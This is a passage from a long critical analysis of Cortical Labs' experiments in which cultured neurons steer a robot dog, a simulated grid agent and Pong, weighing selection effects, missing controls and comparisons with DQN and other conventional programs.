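Kagan hopes neurons can help with control above the level of walking. He told Nield that robots "still struggle with the higher order control" needed to learn quickly or adapt, which is a reasonable case for trying something new there. However, choosing between left, ahead and right is a very small example of such control. Conventional software can also adapt to some changes without new training. The Leeds robot's second network was trained only on flat ground and still handled rocks, roots and wood chips.

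### How much is known about the dog's own rules?

There are no published frequencies, electrode positions, rewards or step times for the Cortical Labs dog. Nield writes that the "setup was the same" in the simulation, but he adds only that electrical signals went to the chip and came back. That description would fit almost any closed loop between cells and a machine, so the dog may have used a different encoder and decoder.

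The dog's walking software is also unknown. Coirault's statement that the robot has no AI model probably means only that no AI model chose its direction. The program that coordinated the legs could have been a trained network, as in the Leeds robot, or rules that engineers wrote by hand.

Whether the cells had to learn anything depends on the missing rules. Suppose the software stimulated the left side of the culture whenever the target was to the left, and treated activity at the electrodes next to the stimulated ones as a command to turn left. Neurons close to a pulse tend to respond most strongly, so the dog could turn the correct way on its first attempt without any learning. Living neurons would still have steered it. With the layout from the closer test, the culture would have had to develop the link between pulses and direction itself. A video of the robot walking to its target would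 look much the same in both cases, but a diagram of the electrodes would distinguish them.

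## Did the cells learn to find the target?

Nobody outside Cortical Labs can answer this for the robot dog, because the company has published no measurements of it. The navigation study's many measurements of the simulated agent suggest some learning but don't prove it. In the best runs, the cultures produced the correct action on 39 per cent of steps in the first episode and 53 per cent in the fifth, while guessing would give 33 per cent. But these were probably 14 runs out of more than 1,200, and the best few of so many would look good even if every culture had acted at random.

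### How the team searched for good settings

In the broad screen, each test of a configuration lasted one episode of 30 steps on the 6 × 6 grid. Zhou and colleagues combined the scores of several cultures on the same configuration, because a single culture's result could easily be a fluke. When they later analysed which settings mattered, they included only configurations with scores from at least four cultures.

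The team also ran the game on random spikes from a simulator to set a pass mark. A trial counted as a top performer if it scored higher than 99 per cent of those random games. About 13 of 1,296 trials would pass by chance alone, so the top performers were only candidates for a closer test.

The team then trained a standard program to predict, from a configuration's settings, whether its score would land in the top 1 per cent. A second method calculated how much each setting contributed to each prediction. The maximum pulse frequency mattered most, and moderate values of 40 to 60 Hz did best. Stronger currents, shorter pulses and faster play also helped. Only about 13 of the 1,296 configurations were in the top 1 per cent, so the program had few successful examples to learn from, and this ranking of the settings is probably rough.

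The best current was the strongest the team tried, and the shortest pulses were among the best, so better values may lie outside the tested range. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that feedback shares these two settings with the encoding, so a stronger current may have helped by making the feedback more effective, not by making the sensor reading clearer to the cells.

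The total of over 4,000 hours covers all 26 cultures, an average of about 154 hours, or six and a half days, each. Most of that time was spent trying out settings. A single run of 150 steps lasted well under an hour, so any learning within a run happened quickly.

### Were there really twelve winners?

The broad screen left 64 configurations for the closer test, and that test left twelve. The values that survived were these:

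| Setting | Closer test | Final twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency (Hz) | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum frequency (Hz) | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Current (millionths of an ampere) | 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pulse width (millionths of a second) | 40, 80 | 40, 80 |
| Ticks per second | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ticks per step | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Possible combinations | 64 | 12 |

The values the team kept, shown in the last column, can be combined in 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 ways, and the twelve configurations cover all of them.

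Living cultures give noisy scores, so if each configuration had passed or failed on its own, the twelve that passed would probably not form a complete grid. Twelve configurations drawn at random from 64 would form one about once in 34 billion draws. Configurations with similar settings probably perform similarly, which makes a complete grid much more likely than that. Still, the simplest explanation is that the team picked the best values of each setting and then counted all their combinations. In that case the study found one favourable range of settings, and some of the twelve may have done little by themselves. Scoring each configuration separately, on cultures not used to choose the twelve, would show which ones work.

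### The two final tests

The closer test used ten new cultures. Five completed 150 steps without a break, and the other five completed five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes of rest between episodes. The team repeated each of the 64 configurations four times, for a total of 256 trials. With five cultures in each trial, that would be 1,280 runs per test, counting one culture's 150 steps as a run.

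The score is the total reward divided by the most an agent could have earned. With the best settings, the cultures scored 3.6 times as much as a baseline in the unbroken test and 5.6 times as much in the test with rests. They also beat the DQN, by a much smaller margin. For the baseline, the team steered the agent with a recording of a culture's spontaneous activity, which couldn't react to the sensor reading, so the agent wandered blindly. The ratios describe the best settings for each culture, not the average run. A high total score also doesn't show that a culture improved with practice, since it could have responded usefully from the start.

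The cultures did better with rests than without, over the same number of steps. Zhou and colleagues wonder whether some slower process of adaptation is at work, though they avoid calling it memory. There are also duller explanations:

- The two tests used different cultures, and five is a small number when cultures vary so much.
- A new episode resets the game, which rescues an agent that has become stuck against a wall.
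- The software measures each region's normal activity again before every episode. In the test with rests this measurement was never more than 30 steps old. In the unbroken test it could be 150 steps old, and if the cells had drifted by then, one region might have looked too busy and caused the same action again and again.

### How often was the action correct?

The clearest evidence about learning is agreement, the share of steps on which the decoded action matches the one the sensor reading calls for. Zhou and colleagues set up two hypotheses. If the culture merely relays activity, the action should be unrelated to the reading, and agreement should stay at chance. If it learns, agreement should rise above chance and keep rising.

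They report agreement for the test with rests. The last column below is the average change from one episode to the next:

| Runs | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Change per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 | +0.033 |
| Top 1%, left and right swapped | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | +0.022 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.012 |
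| Medium without cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | +0.005 |

Agreement in the top runs was practically flat over the first four episodes, and almost all of the improvement came in the fifth. The test ended there, so nobody knows whether the cultures would have stayed at 0.53, improved further or fallen back.

The team also compared maps of the cells' activity. In an example from the first episode, most of the activity was close to the encoding electrodes. By the fifth episode, it had spread across the decoding regions, as one would expect if the culture had developed a link between the two.

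### Chips without cells

The team ran matching configurations on chips that held only the nutrient medium, and agreement stayed around 0.09. This is good evidence that the electronics cannot do the task alone, as they might if, for example, stimulation pulses leaked into the recordings and the software mistook them for useful spikes.

It may seem odd that the empty chips scored so far below chance. However, chance is one in three only for an agent that picks its actions at random. An agent that always repeats one action gets a different figure, which follows from the layout of the grid:

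- **Always turning right.** The agent spins on the spot and faces four directions in turn. The food is ahead once, to the left once, and to the right or behind twice, so turning right is correct half the time.
- **Always turning left.** The food is to the left once in four steps, which gives 0.25.
- **Always moving forward.** The agent walks at most five squares and then pushes against the barrier. The food can no longer be ahead, so every further step is wrong. Two or three correct steps out of 30 would give 0.07 to 0.10.

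Only the last of these fits. With few or no spikes to count, the decoder therefore probably defaulted to "forward" nearly every time. Zhou and colleagues do not report which actions the empty chips produced, but they report that the change per episode was exactly zero in at least half of these runs, as it would be if the agent kept making the same moves.

A living culture that fired at random and learned nothing would still reach about 0.33, well above the score of an empty chip, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.39 does not measure learning.

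By the same arithmetic, an agent that spun to the right forever would score 0.50 without reaching any food, so agreement alone doesn't show that an agent is finding food. The top runs were not spinning. If they had been, swapping left and right would have cut their agreement to 0.25, but it was still 0.41 in the fifth episode.

### Scrambled decoding

As another control, the team rescored the recordings of the top runs after changing which region of the chip stood for which action. Three regions can be matched to three actions in six ways, only one of which is correct. Under the five wrong assignments, average agreement fell slightly, from 0.32 in the first episode to 0.29 in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on the correct match between regions and actions.

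That average contains no new information, though. In any step, exactly two of the six assignments give the most active region the correct action, so the six agreement figures always add up to 2. A higher true figure therefore means a lower average for the other five. With a true agreement of 0.53, the other five must average (2 − 0.53) ÷ 5 = 0.29, which is what the team found.

When the team swapped left and right but left "forward" alone, the runs kept about two-thirds of their improvement per episode. The swap makes correct turns count as wrong but doesn't affect correct forward moves. If the cultures had mainly learned which way to turn, they would have appeared to get worse with practice after the swap. This suggests that the agents mostly got better at moving forward at the right moments, which Zhou and colleagues also conclude.

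There is also some sign that turning improved. The difference between the two versions is how many more times the agent turned the correct way than the opposite way. Out of 392 steps, this surplus was between 8 and 23 in each of the first four episodes and 47 in the fifth. That is still small, and a robot that had really learned to steer left and right would have a much larger surplus.

Scrambling the labels afterwards cannot distinguish learning from luck, because the team had selected these runs for doing well under the true labels. A lucky run would also lose its advantage when the labels changed. A more convincing test would assign the regions differently from the start and let living cultures practise with the new assignment, which they should also learn if feedback teaches them.

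### Could luck and selection explain the result?

The top 1 per cent seems to consist of 14 runs, with 28 of the 30 steps in each episode counted. Every published agreement figure for this group is a whole number divided by 392 (207 ÷ 392 = 0.5281, for example), and 392 is 14 × 28. Zhou and colleagues describe the group as the top configurations, but 1 per cent of 64 configurations would be less than one. The same method gives 24 runs for the bottom group, perhaps because several tied for last place.

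These counts do not appear in the paper, and neither do the estimates that follow. Suppose that no culture learned anything and every action was a random pick. An average run would then be correct on 50 of its 150 steps. Agreement would vary around 0.333 with a standard deviation of √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 150) = 0.0385. The highest 1 per cent of a bell curve lies, on average, 2.67 standard deviations above the middle. If the team had ranked such runs by agreement, the top group would average

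0.333 + 2.67 × 0.0385 ≈ 0.44

The real top group averaged 0.40 over the five episodes, slightly below this estimate, so selection could explain all of its lead over chance. The lower figure makes sense if the team ranked the runs by score, because runs with high scores do not always have high agreement.

Selection has more trouble explaining why the lead came so late. Luck of this kind should raise all five episodes about equally, unless the ranking gave extra weight to the last one. The possibilities compare as follows:

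| | Episodes 1–4, average | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real top 1% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Pure luck, ranked on all five episodes | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Pure luck, ranked on the fifth episode only | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The real figures look more like the bottom row than the middle one. Zhou and colleagues do not give the ranking rule for this analysis, but elsewhere they define performance as the total score over all the steps, so they most likely ranked the runs by total score. If they had ranked the runs by their last episode, the resemblance would be strong evidence against learning, but nothing indicates that they did.

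In that case the late rise is hard to attribute to random picks. At least three-quarters of the 14 runs improved, and their average improvement was more than four times the typical error for 14 random runs. The rest of the top 5 per cent, about 49 runs, also improved, though much less. Their agreement works out at 0.36, 0.37, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.41, so the improvement was not limited to a handful of exceptional runs.

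### Drift could look like learning

The same pattern could also arise without learning or an unusual ranking rule. Living neurons keep changing, so a culture's responses may drift during a run for reasons unrelated to feedback. Some cultures will happen to drift towards the correct actions and others away from them. Ranking by total score would then put the first group at the top, where they would seem to learn, and the second at the bottom, where they would seem to get steadily worse.

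In the study, agreement in the bottom 1 per cent fell from 0.21 to 0.16. In the much larger 10 per cent groups, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.42 at the top and fell from 0.28 to 0.24 at the bottom.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline differently. The empty chips stayed flat while the worst cultures changed, which they take as a sign that the cells were adapting in a way that did not suit the task. They also think the contrast between best and worst shows how much the configuration matters. Both may be true, but the top and bottom groups consist of individual runs, so the same configuration could have runs in each. The difference in improvement between the groups is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0005, about the lowest the team's test could produce, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. But the test does not show why the groups differ, and runs that only drifted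 would also pass it if they were sorted into best and worst.

An average over all the runs would help a great deal in telling learning from drift, and the team must already have the data. If cultures only drift, the ups and downs should roughly cancel out, leaving average agreement level from the first episode to the fifth. Average agreement across all of the twelve configurations' runs, about 240 including the bad ones, should rise if those configurations promote learning.

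### How well do the team's precautions work?

Zhou and colleagues did quite a lot to guard against lucky results. They repeated every configuration in the closer test four times. They also combined scores across cultures, which makes flukes much smaller. If they had ranked whole trials by the average agreement of five cultures, luck alone would raise the top 1 per cent to only about 0.38, slightly below the actual 0.40.

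However, for the agreement analysis, the team probably ranked single runs rather than trial averages. One per cent of 256 trials is about three trials, or 15 runs at most, but the bottom group has 24 runs. If so, averaging does not protect these figures.

The best precaution was to change the cultures, and even the mix of cell types, between the two stages. Settings that suited only the quirks of the original cultures would probably have failed on the new ones. This supports the idea that some ways of stimulating cells work better than others. But the final twelve configurations and the top 1 per cent of runs both came from the closer test itself, and were not tested on a third set of cultures.

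### Earlier trials may have left traces

If each culture in the closer test took part in all 256 trials, a typical "first episode" came after more than a hundred earlier trials with various configurations. The rise from 0.39 to 0.53 was therefore not measured in cultures new to the task.

The cultures rested for two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes. To improve from one episode to the next, a culture must keep some of what it has learned through a two-minute rest. It should then also carry some of that learning into the next trial, where it might help or get in the way. Zhou and colleagues say they cannot rule out such carry-over. They mixed up the order of the configurations so that no setting would rise or fall steadily over time. This stops the ageing of the cells from favouring one value over another, but it doesn't erase the effects of the previous trial. The team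 suggests varying the length of the rests, which would show how long any change lasts.

Every episode also used the same random seed, a number that fixes where the food appears. This makes scores easier to compare because every culture gets the same course. But a culture could also do better by falling into a routine that happens to suit that course. Moving the food after the fifth episode would show whether the cells respond to the smell or repeat a pattern.

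Even if the learning is real, it may not extend to harder tasks. The team acknowledges that the method may not work with richer, continuously changing input. A robot with a camera would have to handle that kind of input.

### The control that is missing

The most useful addition would be a control with living cells that get the same stimulation but no useful feedback. Random spikes, recordings and empty chips cannot adapt, so they can't show how living cultures change without that feedback.

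Cortical Labs has used this kind of control before. Its Pong study, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), reported that cultures improved with feedback but showed no learning when they received the stimulus alone. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes a similar control with a virtual robot. In the main experiment, stimulation began when the robot approached a wall and stopped when the cells' activity moved it away. In the control, the stimulation stopped at random times, whatever the cells did.

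In the navigation study, the equivalent would be to play each culture the feedback from another culture's run. The cells would receive the same mixture of patterned and random pulses, but the pulses would be unrelated to their own actions. The team could rank these runs in the same way and look at the top 1 per cent. If their agreement also jumped to around 0.5 in the fifth episode, drift and selection would explain the original rise. If it stayed flat, feedback would be the likely cause, and there would be a good case that the cells had learned.

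## Did the cells learn faster than conventional AI?

In the simulated grid task, the best cultures scored higher than a conventional AI program after the same number of practice steps. The program was far quicker when measured in minutes, and simpler programs could probably have beaten both. These results don't apply to the robot dog, because Cortical Labs has published no comparison between the dog and any other controller.

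### How a DQN learns

The program was a DQN, a type that DeepMind developed in the 2010s to play Atari video games. For each possible action, a DQN estimates how much reward will follow, immediately and later. These estimates are called Q-values. At each step of the grid task, the program calculates Q-values for turning left, moving forward and turning right, and usually picks the action with the highest one.

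The first estimates are arbitrary. After every step, the program works out a better figure for the action it has just taken:

target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the new situation)

The factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less than immediate ones. The program then adjusts its network to move the old estimate part of the way towards the target.

Suppose the food is to the left, and the agent turns left and earns nothing. The food is now straight ahead, where the program already assigns moving forward a value of 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the target for the turn is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the correct turn gains value even though it earned no reward. The cells' training included no such calculation. If a turn earned zero, as the rules suggest, the cells received random pulses after it.

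A DQN also has to make some random moves, or it might never discover a better action. It typically makes many at first and fewer later.

Zhou and colleagues carefully tuned their eight-unit DQN, trying about 9,500 combinations of five settings. The settings covered how strongly each step changes the network, how often it trains, how often it refreshes the older copy of itself used to calculate targets, how many random moves remain at the end, and how quickly random moves fall to that level. They chose the settings for the same short practice that the cultures had.

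Learning from each step only once held the DQN back. A standard DQN stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly, but the team wanted to match the cultures, which cannot go back over a recorded step. Reusing old steps takes no extra moves on the grid, so it would probably have helped the DQN in a contest that counts moves. The cultures also had two-minute rests between episodes, when the cells could go on changing, and the DQN could have used those breaks to train on stored steps.

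### What the comparison found

With 150 unbroken steps, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN. With five 30-step episodes separated by rests, they scored 1.25 times as high. Both differences were statistically significant. The DQN needed at least 20 episodes, or 600 steps, to match what the cultures reached after five episodes.

The team also let the DQN practise for up to 1,000 episodes, 200 times the original amount. Its score levelled off near 0.75 of the maximum. The cultures never had that much practice in a single trial, so nobody knows where their scores would have levelled off. Zhou and colleagues note that those scores still seemed to be rising when the test ended.

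In one respect, the ratios understate how impressive the result is. The DQN's formula uses the exact size of the reward, so finding food counts for much more than moving one square closer. The cells received one of only two kinds of feedback each time, and their responses were noisy.

However, the DQN started each run with a fresh network, while the cultures may have retained something from earlier trials. A culture that took part in all 256 trials went through 256 × 150 = 38,400 steps, more than the 30,000 in the DQN's longest runs. The configurations varied, but all used the lowest frequency for "left" and the highest for "right or behind", so anything a culture retained from one trial could have been useful in the next. If the cultures retained much, the claim that they needed only 150 steps is wrong. A test on cultures that had never done the task would settle this.

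### "Faster" means fewer steps, not less time

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each interaction with its surroundings. This is the sense in which the cultures were faster. It says nothing about how long an interaction takes or how much computing it needs, and on the clock the order is reversed:

| | Culture | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the cultures' final score | 150 | At least 600 |
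| Time per step | 6 or 12 seconds | About 0.01 seconds (a generous estimate) |
| Practice time | 15 or 30 minutes | From about 6 seconds |
| Rests | 8 minutes | None |

At that speed, the DQN could finish 1,000 episodes in five minutes. A culture would need at least 50 hours for the same number, not counting rests.

The search for good settings shows a similar gap. If the team ran each of the 9,500 DQN settings once for 150 steps, the search would take about four hours on one computer. The search with cultures took more than 4,000 hours, although many cultures ran in parallel.

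Sample efficiency matters more for a physical robot, which has to walk to complete each step, wears out and sometimes falls over. If each move took two seconds, 600 steps with a DQN would take 20 minutes. A culture would need 150 steps of 8 or 14 seconds, including the move, which would take 20 or 35 minutes, not counting the rests. Even on a robot, the slow stimulation and feedback would use up roughly all the time saved by needing fewer steps.

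Engineers can also avoid most of the walking by training the program in simulation first. The two networks in the Leeds robot learned to walk this way within hours. A culture can practise in simulation too, as one did in the navigation study, but this doesn't make each step any faster because the cells still need the same amount of time.

### Nine numbers would be enough

A programmer can solve the grid task without any learning by writing a three-line rule that matches each sensor reading to its correct action. Comparing this rule with a culture may seem unfair, because a person worked it out in advance. A program can also learn the rule by trial and reward, without a neural network. It stores nine Q-values in a table, one for each pairing of the three readings with the three actions. All of them start at zero, and the program updates one after each step, using the same formula as a DQN.

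If random play produced all nine combinations equally often, trying each at least once would take about 25 steps on average, which is less than one episode. Turns need more practice because their value comes from the step that follows. Even so, a table would very likely learn the rule within 150 steps. Zhou and colleagues did not include this test, which would take an afternoon to program.

A table may well learn this task faster than a DQN. The DQN produces the same nine values from a network with about 43 adjustable numbers, so changing the estimate for "left" also shifts the estimates for "ahead" and "right". Sharing numbers like this helps when there are millions of possible situations, such as the images on a screen, but it mostly hinders learning when there are only three. There are only 27 possible rules that assign one action to each reading, far fewer than the 9,500 settings the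 team tried for the DQN.

Zhou and colleagues left out methods based on rules and tables because they consider them "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial neural networks. They wanted the DQN to show how difficult the task is and what kind of learning takes place, and they kept the sensor simple partly so that modern AI programs could do well.

This is a fair reason to include a DQN, since a table adds little if the question is whether a culture's progress resembles that of an artificial network. It's a weaker reason to leave the table out, because a table does learn, and the study's abstract emphasises that the cultures outperformed "optimized silicon-based DQN agents". Readers will naturally take this as a contest between living cells and computers, and a fair contest would include the computing method that suits the task.

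The simple rule may also explain why the DQN stopped improving at 0.75. Suppose the food is three squares ahead and three to the left, the smell depends on straight-line distance, and the sensor outputs "ahead" when two directions are equal. An agent that follows the rule then zigzags to the food in nine steps, while the shortest route takes seven. If the maximum score assumes the shortest route, an agent couldn't reach it even by using this sensor perfectly. The DQN may therefore have learned nearly everything the sensor allows. Running the three-line rule for a few hundred episodes would test this.

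### Comparing the best with the best

The team got the ratios of 1.18 and 1.25 by ranking the settings on each side and comparing the same top percentage from each. This method can favour whichever side has the more variable scores.

Here is an invented example. Two groups of players both average 0.20, and their scores follow a bell curve. One group is steady, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other is erratic, with 0.10. The top 1 per cent, who are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the middle, then score:

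- **Steady group:** 0.20 + 2.67 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33
- **Erratic group:** 0.20 + 2.67 × 0.10 ≈ 0.47

The best of the erratic group score 1.4 times as high as the best of the steady group, although the two groups are equally good on average. That ratio is larger than either of the ratios in the study.

It isn't obvious which side this favoured. Living cells are noisy, but a DQN's scores also depend on luck, because it starts with random numbers and makes random moves. A search through 9,500 settings also includes many bad ones, which spreads the scores out. If the team averaged more runs for each DQN setting than for each culture setting, luck would have lifted the DQN's best scores less.

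The team tested significance with the Brunner–Munzel test, which allows for groups that differ in size and variation. But they applied it after picking the top scorers, and it can't correct for that selection. The usual remedy is to choose the best settings on each side and then score them again in new runs. Settings that did well only by luck will score lower the second time. The new runs would take minutes for the DQN and some days of machine time for the cultures, which seems worth it for the study's most quoted result.

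### Earlier comparisons with video games

Cortical Labs had claimed high sample efficiency before. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) returned to the company's earlier Pong experiment, in which cultures moved a paddle to hit a ball. They found that connections between parts of a culture changed during play, and compared the cultures' learning with that of AI programs.

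An earlier version of the comparison, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), used human and mouse cortical cells and three programs: a DQN, A2C and PPO. A DQN chooses the action with the highest Q-value, while A2C and PPO adjust their choice of action directly. The cultures played a simplified Pong for 20 minutes, the programs played for about as long, and the cultures played better on several measures. The programs received the game in different forms, from a full image to a few coordinates, in case a large image was slowing them down, but the cultures still learned faster.

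These three programs are well known for reaching high scores, not for learning quickly. The original Atari version of the DQN practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. Such a program has barely begun to learn after twenty minutes, so the result shows that the cultures changed quickly but not that they are unusually good learners. EfficientZero, a 2021 program built to learn from little practice, would be a more suitable comparison. It matched or beat a human tester in about half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. Pong, like the grid task, also has a very simple solution, which is to move the paddle towards the ball.

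In the Doom demonstration, Sean Cole combined the neurons with a standard learning program, and the combination outperformed the program alone, according to Scientific American. The cells may have contributed to this result, but Cole warned that the software reading the neurons could also learn. A program with an extra trainable part may do better for that reason alone. A better comparison would keep the rest of the system the same and replace the cells' spikes with random ones.

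### Do fifteen cultures work better than one?

HIVE, a system of fifteen linked CL1s, scored much higher than any single culture. Cortical Labs presented it in Washington on 26 and 27 October 2026, at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence. The machines are linked because a culture can perform well one day and badly the next. In WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), Kagan says a useful system can't depend on one culture working perfectly every time. If one machine in HIVE stops responding, the others carry on.

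The company reported two tests. In the first, the system had to recognise symbols, and linking seven machines raised its accuracy from about 80 to 99 per cent. In the second, it guided a simulated figure across a grid to a goal. The scores below are shares of the maximum, and the last row comes from the navigation study:

| Controller | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| DQN | About 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
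| Several CL1s deciding each move together | About 70% |
| Groups of CL1s, each with its own part of the task | About 80% |
| DQN after up to 1,000 episodes | About 75% |

The best single CL1 scored 1.25 times as high as the DQN (40 ÷ 32), exactly the ratio in the navigation study's test with rests, so the first two rows probably come from that study or from the same test. If so, 32 per cent is what a DQN achieves after only 150 steps. With more practice, a DQN does about as well as HIVE. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, describes the contest in much broader terms. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, uses a similar headline but says further down that the results are preliminary and apply only to these experiments and this one AI model.

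Much of the gain could come from simple voting. If seven machines are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 97 per cent of the time. With four symbols, the wrong votes are usually split among three alternatives, so the most popular answer is right about 99 per cent of the time. This matches the company's figure and doesn't require the cells in one machine to affect the cells in another. It is only a possible explanation, because the number of symbols and the way HIVE combined its answers are not public.

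Voting is a sensible way to get steady results from inconsistent parts. Engineers use it with conventional programs too, so a fair test would compare fifteen cultures with fifteen DQNs that also vote. Fifteen CL1s draw about 340 watts, so HIVE loses some of the power advantage that the company advertises for a single unit.

More surprisingly, WATTBA and Edwards both report that the linked machines divided the work among themselves without being trained to. But both also write that the researchers divided the task between groups of machines in the highest-scoring grid test. These statements may refer to different tests, or the cells may have specialised further within the researchers' division. Either way, the 80 per cent score is not clear evidence that cells organise themselves.

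Cultures could also appear to specialize by chance. Every culture grows differently, so one may tend to produce left turns and another forward moves before any training. Software that gives more weight to each culture's best action would then make it look as if the cultures had divided the work. To show that they had, the company would need to measure what each machine did before and after it was linked to the others. It could also disconnect one machine and see whether a particular part of the task failed. The researchers say they next want to find out how the linked cultures pass signals and feedback to one another, so this part of HIVE is apparently not yet well understood.

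### Do robots still struggle with where and when?

Kagan told Nield that robots still have difficulty determining where and when to act. That is reasonable for unfamiliar places, but it doesn't fit the task the dog performed. If the robot had a map marked with its position and the target, a conventional program could calculate the shortest route. Researchers published a method for this, A* search, in 1968 as part of their work on an early mobile robot called Shakey.

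By 2025, conventional systems could do much more than that. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, Nvidia and other institutions presented one such system, NaVILA, that year. A person gives a robot dog an instruction in ordinary language, such as to leave the room and stop at a certain chair. An AI model combines the instruction with images from the robot's camera and outputs short commands, such as to turn right by 30 degrees or walk forward 75 centimetres, which a separate walking program carries out. In real homes, offices and outdoor areas, the robot completed about 88 per cent of its instructions. The AI model does the same job as the culture in the Cortical Labs dog but handles far more information. Driverless taxis also decide where and when to move, in traffic and with passengers.

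These systems learn from huge amounts of data before anyone uses them, and most learn little or nothing afterwards. If a motor weakens or a camera gets knocked sideways, they can cope only as far as their training covers such problems. Kagan's point about learning quickly when conditions change is therefore the stronger part of his argument, but there is no published evidence yet that a culture can do this in a robot. WATTBA reports that the researchers limit their claim to one task and don't say that cultured neurons beat AI in general.

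A fairly cheap experiment could test Kagan's claim. Different controllers would each steer the same robot dog in the same room, with the same directional cue and the same three commands. The controllers would be cultures new to the task, a nine-value table, a DQN that can reuse its past steps, and random choice. After a hundred steps, the experimenters would swap the left and right commands without warning and count how many more steps each controller needed to reach the target reliably again. The three-line rule would fail this test because it cannot change. The table would recover after replacing a few of its nine values. If the cultures recovered in fewer steps than the table, averaged over every run and not just the best few, Kagan would have good evidence for his claim.

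## Why would electrical feedback change what the cells do?

Neurons in a dish gain nothing from finding food on a grid or steering a robot to a target, so something about the feedback pulses themselves has to change them. Cortical Labs believes the key is how predictable the pulses are. The idea comes from a theory of the brain called the free energy principle, and the company tested it in a 2022 study using the video game Pong. The cultures got slightly better at the game, but ordinary changes in the connections between neurons could also explain that. In several later experiments by various groups, software probably did most of the learning.

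### The Pong experiment

Kagan and colleagues' system, DishBrain, used neurons from mouse embryos or human neurons grown from stem cells, on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. Eight of these delivered information about the ball. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which one was active, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 Hz as the ball approached. Every hundredth of a second, software counted the spikes in two groups of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which group was more active.

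The cultures received very different stimulation after a hit and after a miss:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses | 100 Hz, regular | 5 Hz, at random times |
| Electrodes | All eight together | Random ones |
| Strength | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| The ball | Play continues | Restarts in a random direction |

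Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the rest. Over 239 sessions, both the mouse and the human cultures made longer rallies in the later period. Chips without cells did not improve, and neither did cultures that received no stimulation or whose paddle moved at random. Kidney cells, which do not fire spikes, showed no learning either.

The empty chips were an important check because some control chips in a pilot study had also seemed to play. The team suspected that the software was counting its own stimulation as spikes. Their first fix did not work reliably, so in the main experiment the software ignored all recordings whenever it delivered a pulse.

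The improvement was small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* estimates from the paper's charts that the average rally grew from 0.7–0.9 hits to 1.0–1.1. The share of balls the paddle missed straight away fell from 50–55 per cent to 48–50 per cent. The human cultures had also started worse than the controls, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start.

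For the human cells, Kagan and colleagues report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is exactly what a standard test gives for 138 independent sessions. But those sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than such a small p-value would normally mean.

A follow-up experiment compared three versions of the game. In the normal version, rallies became longer over time. In a "silent" version, stimulation stopped for a few seconds after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In a version without feedback, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Neither of these last two versions produced a significant improvement over time, although performance ended up better in the silent version than in the one without feedback.

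Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the work was "super cool" but not surprising, because networks in the brain learn this way too. She described the results as simple circuit responses.

### The free energy principle, step by step

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and one of the Pong study's authors, developed the free energy principle. Applied to Pong, the argument goes as follows:

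1. A network of neurons receives input, and its connections act as a rough model of what input to expect. Supporters speak of the network's "beliefs", but the word has a technical meaning here and doesn't imply conscious thought.
2. Every input has a surprise value, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. If a pulse always comes from the same electrode, p is 1 and the surprise is 0 bits. If it is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, p is ⅛ and the surprise is 3 bits.
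3. Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of the input, which is usually impractical. A network can instead reduce variational free energy, which equals the surprise plus the error in the network's estimate of the causes. This error is never negative, so free energy is an upper limit on surprise.
4. There are two ways to reduce it. The network can change its model to fit the input, or it can act so that the input fits the model.
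5. Random pulses contain no pattern, so a better model doesn't help. The remaining option is to act in a way that leads to fewer random pulses, which in Pong means hitting the ball.

As a comparison, Kagan told Scientific American that people can live in a world where reaching for a can of drink has the result they expect, but not in one where the can sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework.

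Kagan and colleagues also measured how varied the cultures' firing was, a quantity called entropy, as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. This is weak support for the theory, because random input would make the firing more varied under almost any theory. Silence after a miss raised entropy even more than random pulses did, although the cultures learned less from it. The team calls the results supportive but "not conclusive".

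### What would count against it?

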